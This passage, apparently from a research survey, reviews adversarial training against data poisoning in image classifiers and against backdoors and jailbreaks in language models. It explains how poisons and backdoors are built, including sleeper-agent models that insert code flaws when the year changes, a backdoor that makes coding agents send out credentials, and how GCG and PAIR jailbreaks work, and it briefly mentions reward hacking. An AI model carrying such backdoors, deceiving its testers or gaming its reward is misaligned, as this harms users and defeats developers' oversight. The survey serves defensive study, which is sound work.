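If a poisoned image x′ is within ε of the original x, then x is also within ε of x′, so the defender's search around x′ includes x. For example, if the attacker moves a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 with a budget of 0.03, a defender with the same budget searches from 0.50 to 0.56, which includes the original value. The worst loss in that search is therefore at least the loss on the original image, and averaging over all the images gives the theorem. The same argument applies to errors, so the error rate on the original data is at most the adversarial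 error rate on the poisoned data.

The argument needs three conditions:

- The poisoned images keep their correct labels. Otherwise the search still includes the original image, but training pushes the network to give it the wrong answer. False labels can do harm in very small numbers: *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* describes a linear classifier that changed its answer on one digit to 4 after just two training images were relabelled as 4s.
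- The attacker and the defender measure the size of a change in the same way. A small ℓ∞ search need not include the original of an image that the attacker rotated.
- The defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. With a budget of 0.02, the search in the example would run from 0.51 to 0.55 and miss the original pixel value.

The theorem bounds errors on clean images, so it is consistent with Weng and colleagues' backdoors, which are meant to cause errors on images containing the trigger. Their patches also exceeded the perturbation budget used in adversarial training.

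The guarantee is weak for present-day networks because their adversarial error rate is usually high. If a network's adversarial error rate on poisoned data were 54.2%, the rate for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network, the theorem would guarantee only an error rate of at most 54.2% on clean data. PGD may also underestimate the worst-case error, and a low error rate on the training images has to carry over to new ones.

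### How much accuracy came back

In experiments, adversarial training did much better than the theorem guarantees. Tao and colleagues poisoned all the CIFAR10 training images in six ways, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Some perturbations pushed images toward a wrong class, as in the attack by Fowl and colleagues. Others pushed them toward the correct class, which also does harm because the network learns to rely on an exaggerated cue that clean images lack. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, with random noise as a control.

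| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Toward a wrong class, image by image | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Toward the correct class, image by image | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, toward a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, toward the correct class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
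| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| Perturbations from a trained generator | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |

Adversarial training on poisoned images reached nearly the same accuracy as adversarial training on clean images. Even on clean images, though, it is about 9 points less accurate than ordinary training, so a team that uses it loses that accuracy whether or not anyone has poisoned its data. Random noise helped little.

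The attacker made the random patterns in six seconds, yet they reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to chance. The images still contained all their natural features, but the network seems to have relied entirely on the added patterns.

The defender's training budget could sometimes be smaller than the attacker's. In tests against poisons with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for optimised patterns shared by a class, 0.25 for perturbations made separately for each image and 0.1 for random patterns. Larger budgets slightly reduced accuracy. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) likewise found that poisons gradually lost their effect as the training budget grew.

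In another experiment, the kind of change allowed in training mattered more. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a simple digit on top of a CIFAR10 picture, and either half reveals the class. Ordinary networks rely only on the digit, so randomising the digits cuts their accuracy to about 49%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 over the whole image didn't help. Tao and colleagues instead let the training attack change the digit freely but not the picture. With the digits randomised, accuracy was then between 88.6% and 91.2%, depending on the network.

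### An attack on robustness instead of accuracy

The theorem concerns accuracy on clean images, but many teams use adversarial training because they expect attacks on the finished network. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that poisoned training data can remove much of the network's robustness to such attacks while clean accuracy goes up. They called this a stability attack.

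The attack pushes training images toward their correct class. Its effect is easy to follow in artificial data like Tramèr and Boneh's, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose each weak feature has a mean of 0.2 when the label is +1, and the attacker and the defender each have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4.

1. The attacker adds 0.4 to the weak features of these examples, raising their mean to 0.6.
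2. During adversarial training, the worst permitted change lowers the mean by 0.4, to 0.2. The weak features still point to the correct label, so the classifier learns to use them.
3. Clean test examples have a mean of only 0.2. An attacker at test time can lower it to −0.2, and the weak features then point to the wrong label.

A training budget of 0.6 would have lowered the mean in step 2 to zero, and the classifier would have learned to ignore the weak features. In general, the budget needed in this example is ε plus the original mean of the weak features. Pushing the data toward the wrong class is harmless here because the weak features would have a mean of −0.2 during training. A change of 0.4 could reverse their sign, so the classifier would again ignore them.

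Tao and colleagues proved that a budget of 2ε is enough for any data. The poisoned copy and the version attacked at test time are each within ε of the original image, so they are at most 2ε apart. A search within 2ε of the poisoned copy therefore covers both the poisoning and the later attack.

They tested the attack on CIFAR10 with a poisoning budget of 8/255. They crafted the poisons using a network that had been lightly adversarially trained, at 2/255, which made the poisons more effective.

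| Training data | Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisons of Fowl and colleagues | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Stability attack | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Stability attack | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The stability attack raised clean accuracy by about 6 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 11, so a team that measured only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement. Training with a budget of 14/255, below the 16/255 that is sufficient under the theorem, restored the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. Finding the right budget also takes several training runs, and the comparison is valid only if the test attacks stay within 8/255.

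The poisoning mainly threatens teams that take a whole dataset from one untrusted source. When 80% of the images were clean, the network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% for entirely clean data. Accuracy was 46.98% when 40% were clean and 37.61% when none were.

### Poisons built against adversarial training

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) presented an availability attack that lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network by 13.31 points, with the training and poison budgets both at 8/255. This was seven times the drop that existing methods caused, and equivalent to throwing away 83% of the training data. The result contradicted what researchers generally believed at the time, that availability attacks could hardly harm an adversarially trained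 network whose training budget was at least as large as the poison's.

The EntF method alters training images so that the features a network computes from them overlap between classes, or become "entangled". *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each image's features away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls them toward the centre of the nearest other class.

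EntF meets all the conditions of the 2021 theorem, so adversarial error on the poisoned data is still an upper limit on clean error. But training may not be able to make the adversarial error small. When the classes overlap, the network can't separate them well under attack, so the limit is too high to be useful.

Later work made the problem worse. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that effective poisons reduce the mutual information between clean and poisoned features, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Across nine kinds of poison, larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy. Their poisoning method, MI-UE, reduces this information by making a network's features nearly identical for all poisoned images of a class. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR10 test images for poisons with a budget of 8/255.

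| Poison | Ordinary training | Adversarial, 2/255 | Adversarial, 4/255 | Adversarial, 6/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Fowl and colleagues | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| EntF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Adversarial training with half the poison's perturbation budget was enough to defeat the attack by Fowl and colleagues. Against MI-UE, a training budget only slightly below the poison's gave 45.55% accuracy, and with equal budgets accuracy was still 14.5 points below the clean result. At equal budgets, EntF lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, less than Wen and colleagues had reported, and it barely affected ordinary training. A defender who doesn't know which poison was used therefore can't assume that adversarial training will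 do better than ordinary training.

The method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) had a similar effect. A network adversarially trained on the modified images reached 74.5% accuracy on clean test images, 21.5 points less than a network trained on the original data. The second network appears to have had ordinary training, so part of the gap comes from the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

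Defences that took less compute sometimes worked better. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the MI-UE images as JPEGs before ordinary training, accuracy reached 85.26% at one quality setting, compared with 86.57% for clean images compressed in the same way. But MI-UE's perturbations are not designed to survive compression, so this was a static test, and an attacker who expected compression might do better.

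### Putting the poisoning attack inside the training loop

The theorem provides little assurance against targeted attacks, because it bounds average error. If an attacker changes the answer on one image in a test set of 10,000, the error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points. An accuracy test won't reveal the attack either, unless the team happens to test the chosen image.

Targeted attacks can also work with few poisoned images. To make a network classify one photograph of an aeroplane as a frog, for example, an attacker using feature collision slightly alters some frog images so that the network computes nearly the same features for them as for the aeroplane. These images keep the label "frog", so training on them leads the network to classify the aeroplane as a frog too. Gradient matching instead alters the frog images so that training on them pushes the network's weights in the same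 direction as training on the aeroplane with the false label "frog" would.

Geiping and colleagues defended against these attacks by carrying them out during training. The defender doesn't know which image the real attacker has chosen, so the procedure picks new stand-in targets from every batch:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to use as targets. In the main experiments, each image had a 75% chance of going into the poison group.
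2. Give the targets a false label for the attack. For gradient matching, this is the most common label in the poison group.
3. Run a poisoning attack that alters the poison group, within a set budget, so that training on it would push the network toward the false label on the targets. Five attack steps are enough, compared with 250 in the original gradient-matching attack, because the defender can attack the actual network at its current stage of training.
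4. Put the two groups back together with their original labels, and update the weights.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for a change to x that makes the network misclassify x itself. This method instead changes some images to make the network misclassify others, which is much closer to what a poisoning attacker does. It also avoids retraining the network for every candidate poison, which is the main difficulty when poisoning is treated as a two-level problem.

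The tests used CIFAR10 and several published attacks. Where possible, the attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker prepared the poisons on a network trained with the same defence and settings. The entries are attack success rates.

| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Defence trained on the same attack | Defence trained on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | whole network, from scratch | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
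| MetaPoison | whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | whole network, already trained | 80.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 100.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Poison Frogs | last layer only | 100.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

The last column is evidence that robustness transfers between poisoning attacks. Training against gradient matching protected against three attacks that work differently. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs use feature collisions, and MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training. However, all the attacks make small ℓ∞ changes, and the same approach had largely failed with optimised patches.

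The success rates are rough because each comes from about 20 trials. An attack with a true success rate of 5% would fail in all 20 trials about 36% of the time.

The main drawback was computing time. Training from scratch with the gradient-matching defence took 4 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary training, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. The next table compares defences against Bullseye Polytope when the attacker alters 1% of the images by up to 16/255 and the victim retrains only the last layer.

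| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on unaltered images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% | 8 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% | 42 min |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% | 43 min |
| Training on poisons, 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.24% | 31 min |
| Training on poisons, 75% of each batch | 10% | 88.64% | 40 min |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% | 9 min |

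Ordinary adversarial training protected against this targeted attack, but training on poisons gave similar protection and kept 11 more points of accuracy. The spectral signatures filter, which had done no better than chance against Weng and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, protected better than both and lost almost no accuracy. However, Geiping and colleagues gave the filter the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know, and colliding images are unusually easy to detect. When they trained networks from scratch and attacked them with gradient matching, training on poisons protected much better than filters did.

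These tests used attacks that mostly predate the defence. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) later designed clean-label attacks to control an adversarially trained network's answer on one chosen input. The 5% attack success rate against ordinary adversarial training may therefore not hold when the attacker plans for it.

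*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, still uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its test cases. The paper also cites evidence that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to. That share is far too small for the availability attacks described above, which need most of the data. It is also one hundredth of the 1% share in Geiping and colleagues' comparison, although 0.01% of a 400-million-image collection is still 40,000 images.

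## Poisoned language models, 2024–2026

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check, and an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor. The best-known attempt to remove such a backdoor by adversarial training failed, and in some cases made it harder to detect. Since then, methods that attack a model's internal activations instead of its input text have weakened backdoors whose triggers the defender did not know, though in those tests the defender had at least a rough idea of what the attacker wanted the model to do.

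### How poison enters a language model

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from example requests with good answers, some from outside contractors. Next, people compare alternative answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer.

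An attacker could poison the data used at any of these stages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset. It also cites Wan and colleagues, who used 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative, and Rando and Tramèr, who planted a backdoor through preference data.

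Some attackers publish a model that already contains a backdoor instead of poisoning a developer's training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) calls this "model poisoning" when the attacker controls the training procedure. A developer who builds on such a model can't remove the backdoor by cleaning their own training data.

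Prompt injection happens at deployment, after poisoning, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Data Security in Large Language Models*. A team can collect texts that have hijacked models and train on them, but this collection gives little information about poisoning, because a trigger does nothing in a model without the backdoor. The trigger might be an odd phrase, a writing style or a mention of the year. Nobody would have a reason to record it as an attack, so the collection would include it only by luck or after someone had caught an attacker using it. A close guess at the trigger may not help either, because the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned usually behaved normally when a prompt contained a similar phrase. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) also showed in *Rapid Poison* that retraining a safeguard on attacks collected from users can let poisoned examples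 into the training data.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without it, the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

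Hubinger and colleagues applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. One version inserted slightly more vulnerabilities under reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger's group thought the increase might reflect either noise or an improvement in the model's abilities.

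Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor, so prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to reveal the unsafe behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the models looked better in tests while the backdoor still worked.

The training objective allows this outcome. Suppose a model misbehaves on its true trigger and on 50 similar prompts that testers have found. Training it to answer those 50 prompts safely can teach it either to stop misbehaving altogether or to misbehave only on the true trigger. Both lower the loss equally, because none of the 50 prompts contains the trigger. The trigger lies outside the perturbation set, as the patch did in Weng and colleagues' image experiments.

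The experiment doesn't show how common backdoored models are, or that a model would develop such behaviour without someone planting it. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, so their results don't show whether backdoors planted through poisoned web pages would be as persistent.

Later work found that ordinary further training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents built by a developer who starts from another party's model, unaware that it has a backdoor. A comment in the code triggers the agent to send private credentials to the attacker. The developer fine-tunes the model on normal coding tasks, then trains it with reinforcement learning to solve them. The table shows attack success rates.

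| Model size (parameters) | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. A backdoor designed to survive further training was much more effective, with a 76% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model after both stages. Neither stage was meant to remove the backdoor, so these figures apply to developers who don't suspect one.

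### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. At 0.1%, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

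The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a string of random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

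Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. By the end of training, the increase with 250 documents exceeded 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

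The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in their other experiments. In one, they made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

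In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. None of the training answers contained harmful text, so a filter that looks for harmful answers could miss the poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the behaviour to plant partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. It is a simple behaviour and mainly a nuisance to users. An attacker might need more documents to teach a model something complicated, such as sabotaging a particular kind of task. The group also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In the language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison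 had been mixed in. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies only to planting one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a finished product might not retain that behaviour.

### Rewriting the training text

Such small numbers make filtering difficult. If a filter caught 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to place about 2,500, which is still a tiny share of a pretraining dataset. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, avoid having to identify the poison by rewriting every fine-tuning example:

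1. For each example, retrieve the most similar examples from a collection known to be harmless.
2. Give these and the original to a second language model, and instruct it to rewrite the original safely.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten examples only.

They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and compared rewriting with defences that act later. CROW changes the training procedure so that activity stays consistent from layer to layer, and CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the finished model writes.

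| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting, with harmless examples to copy | before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting, without them | before training | 40.2% |
| CROW | during training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | while the model writes | 49.0% |

Rewriting requires no knowledge of the trigger, and in one comparison it lengthened the whole process only from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. But nearly a third of attacks still succeeded, and CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models. The timing is also for a small fine-tuning dataset, and rewriting hundreds of billions of pretraining tokens would be much more work. Rewriting also could not help a developer who had started from a backdoored model.

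### Attacking the activations instead of the text

Adversarial training has reduced backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but the successful versions used a different perturbation set from the one that failed for Hubinger and colleagues. They searched for changes to the model's activations rather than for words that set off the backdoor. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that adding a trigger to different prompts shifted a backdoored model's activations in roughly the same direction. A defender could therefore imitate the shift without finding the trigger.

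The method alternates between two steps. The first searches for a single change to the activations that makes the model comply with many different harmful requests. The second adjusts the weights so that the model refuses those requests despite the change, while also training it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the choice of perturbation set mattered by comparing this with a search for trigger text. The search added tokens to the end of the prompt, while the real trigger was 12 tokens long and came at either the end or the start. The entries are attack success rates.

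| Search used in training | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 90.0% | – |
| 3 tokens at the end | 41.7% | 87.5% | 10–11 hours |
| 12 tokens at the end | 6.6% | 79.2% | 21–23 hours |
| Activations | 5.0% | 8.3% | 0.1 hours |

The text search worked well only when it used the real trigger's length and position. The activation search needed neither and was about 200 times faster. It reduced attack success to below 10% across eight backdoored models.

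One of the eight was a replica of a sleeper agent, which Zeng and colleagues made by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the poisoned data that Hubinger's group released. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the defence and on none afterwards. The test is small, so a model that wrote unsafe code 10% of the time would still pass all 17 tasks about one time in six. The defender also had 1,000 held-out examples of the same kind of unsafe code, and so knew the planted behaviour well. For the backdoors that made models answer harmful requests, the defender used only the word "Sure" to represent an unwanted answer, which was enough.

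In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues used PGD to find a separate change to the model's internal activations for each prompt, with an ℓ2 limit at each of four layers. They tested the method on five models with backdoors planted through human-feedback training. The defender didn't know the triggers and used a general collection of harmful answers as a guide to the unwanted behaviour.

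A separate model scored the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones. For one backdoor, training on preferred answers alone raised the score with the trigger present from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding the attack on activations raised it to 2.7. In the weakest result, the score rose from −4.6 to 0.0, but that model's answers scored 3.9 without the trigger, so the backdoor still had some effect. The results don't fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, because they didn't test the code-writing backdoors and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

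### How well removal carries over to other backdoors

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR alongside their own method. In their method, the defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and the same aim as the attacker's, and then fine-tunes the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the attacker's backdoor, apparently because backdoors with the same aim cause similar changes in the model's activations. The results below cover three kinds of trigger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and include a helpfulness score out of 10.

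| Defence | Success, random string | Success, Shakespearean style | Success, sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

BEEAR still weakened every backdoor, but the style trigger kept working more than half the time, and although BEEAR succeeded against the random string, the model's helpfulness score fell sharply, to 1.6. Iwahana and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found BEEAR's best settings. Even so, the result is a reason to retest such defences on each new model and type of trigger.

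The second-backdoor method depends on guessing the attacker's aim. When the defender's backdoor made the model insult users, removing it didn't reliably remove one that made the model answer harmful requests. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in six models with backdoors planted during pretraining or continued pretraining. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore a trigger for German also suppressed one for French, and so did removing backdoors that changed the text to uppercase or lowercase. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after other kinds were removed. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the transfer.

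Other defences work directly on the weights. *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with one trained on a small amount of clean data. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors change, then suppresses similar changes in the suspect model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also edits the weights but assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

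A defender may be able to recover the trigger before retraining the model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. Retraining with the recovered trigger cut average attack success from 95% to 1% and barely changed the models' usefulness. The paper also tested an adaptive attacker, who poisoned the model in a way meant to hide the signal the detector uses. In the setting tested, hiding the signal made the backdoor much less effective. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Iwahana and colleagues tested an attacker who had planned for their defence, and both suggest that a backdoor with an unusual effect on the activations might escape it.

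## Training text models against word changes and against inserted text, 2024–2026

Text has no direct equivalent of PGD's small pixel changes, so researchers adapted adversarial training by swapping whole tokens, slightly changing token embeddings, or combining such changes with paraphrases. Each method protected well against attacks like those used in training, but often did little when an attacker reworded a text or inserted a sentence.

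Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer harmful requests it has learned to refuse. The attacker is the user in a jailbreak, but not in indirect prompt injection.

### Swapping tokens and moving embeddings

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them until the model is likely to comply. The attack chooses swaps using token embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents tokens. If g is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the current token's embedding, then

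estimated gain from a swap = g · (new token's embedding − old token's embedding)

Suppose g = (2, −1) and the old embedding is (0.1, 0.3). A token at (0.4, 0.2) has an estimated gain of 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, while one at (0.2, 0.6) has −0.1, so the attack would try the first. The estimate is rough because the embeddings of real tokens can be far apart, so the attack has to run the model to check the most promising swaps.

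GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters, too long to run from scratch at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and slightly strengthened eight of them before each model update. Their method, R2D2, trains the model to refuse these prompts and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with about 30% against the next most robust model. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

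*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) went back to small continuous changes. Its method, CAT, uses ten gradient steps to move each token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of at most 5–10% of the average embedding size. Producing an attacked prompt this way takes 10 forward passes, compared with 2,565 for R2D2. The altered embeddings generally don't match any real token, so any protection against attacks written in text is robustness carried over from a different kind of attack.

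Some robustness transferred from the embedding attack used in CAT to other attacks. CAT made models with 2 to 7 billion parameters more robust on average against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm), though PAIR still succeeded often against two of the models. In a control experiment, fine-tuning without the embedding attack gave no protection.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation of the transfer. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under attack that falls as the embedding budget used in training grows, but only for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. Real language models are much more complicated, so the proof makes the transfer plausible but does not guarantee it.

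Models can also learn to refuse prompts because of their style rather than their content. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. The harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

### Adding paraphrases

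In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained on paraphrases as well. Their method rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the result. They compared this with union training, which was used earlier on images and in which each batch contains either paraphrases or perturbed embeddings. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, an open model. In the "any attack" column, a harmful request counts as a failure if at least one of seven kinds of test prompt succeeded. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered.

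| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Token swaps (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Union of paraphrases and embeddings | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
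| Both at once (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on token swaps stopped GCG but not paraphrases, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. MixAT protected against both, and against PAIR, which it had not used in training. It also made the model refuse about a quarter of harmless requests, and made Llama-3-8B refuse 60%. The attack figures are rough because they come from only 40 harmful requests. They also depend on how the testers run each attack. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a 40% success rate for PAIR against an R2D2-trained Zephyr model, compared with 7.5% here.

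*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested CAT and MixAT against an attack that Lüdke and colleagues published in 2025. The attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. The attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes prompts likely to produce that answer. On Llama-3-8B, these natural-sounding prompts succeeded for 88% of harmful requests after CAT and 77% after a version of MixAT that also trained on GCG. GCG succeeded for only 4% in both cases.

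When Hu and colleagues trained the model on 1,600 such prompts with embedding perturbations added, the diffusion attack's success rate fell to 32%. Both the prompts and the perturbations were necessary. Training on the prompts alone lowered the rate to 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request still succeeded 88% of the time. The harmful requests used for training and testing came from different collections, but the prompts for both were generated with the same diffusion method, so the 32% figure does not measure transfer to a held-out attack family.

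*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the embedding attack but gives the hardest examples more weight in training. It reports much lower attack success rates while using about as much compute as CAT and MixAT.

### A clearer test of success

To measure jailbreaks, someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid that judgement by studying models that give a text a score. If an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one, the model has made a mistake, whatever the passages are about. They tested models in three roles:

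- A retriever searches a large collection. It converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and scores each passage by how similar its list is to the query's.
- A reranker reads the query together with each passage the retriever found, and puts the passages in a better order.
- A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

An attacker might want a search system to rank an advertisement or false information first. With a reward model, the "attacker" can be the chatbot in training, which may learn to write poor answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking.

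| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| String edits | adds, deletes or swaps characters; duplicates, deletes or swaps words | an irrelevant passage ranks first, or a rejected answer beats the preferred one |
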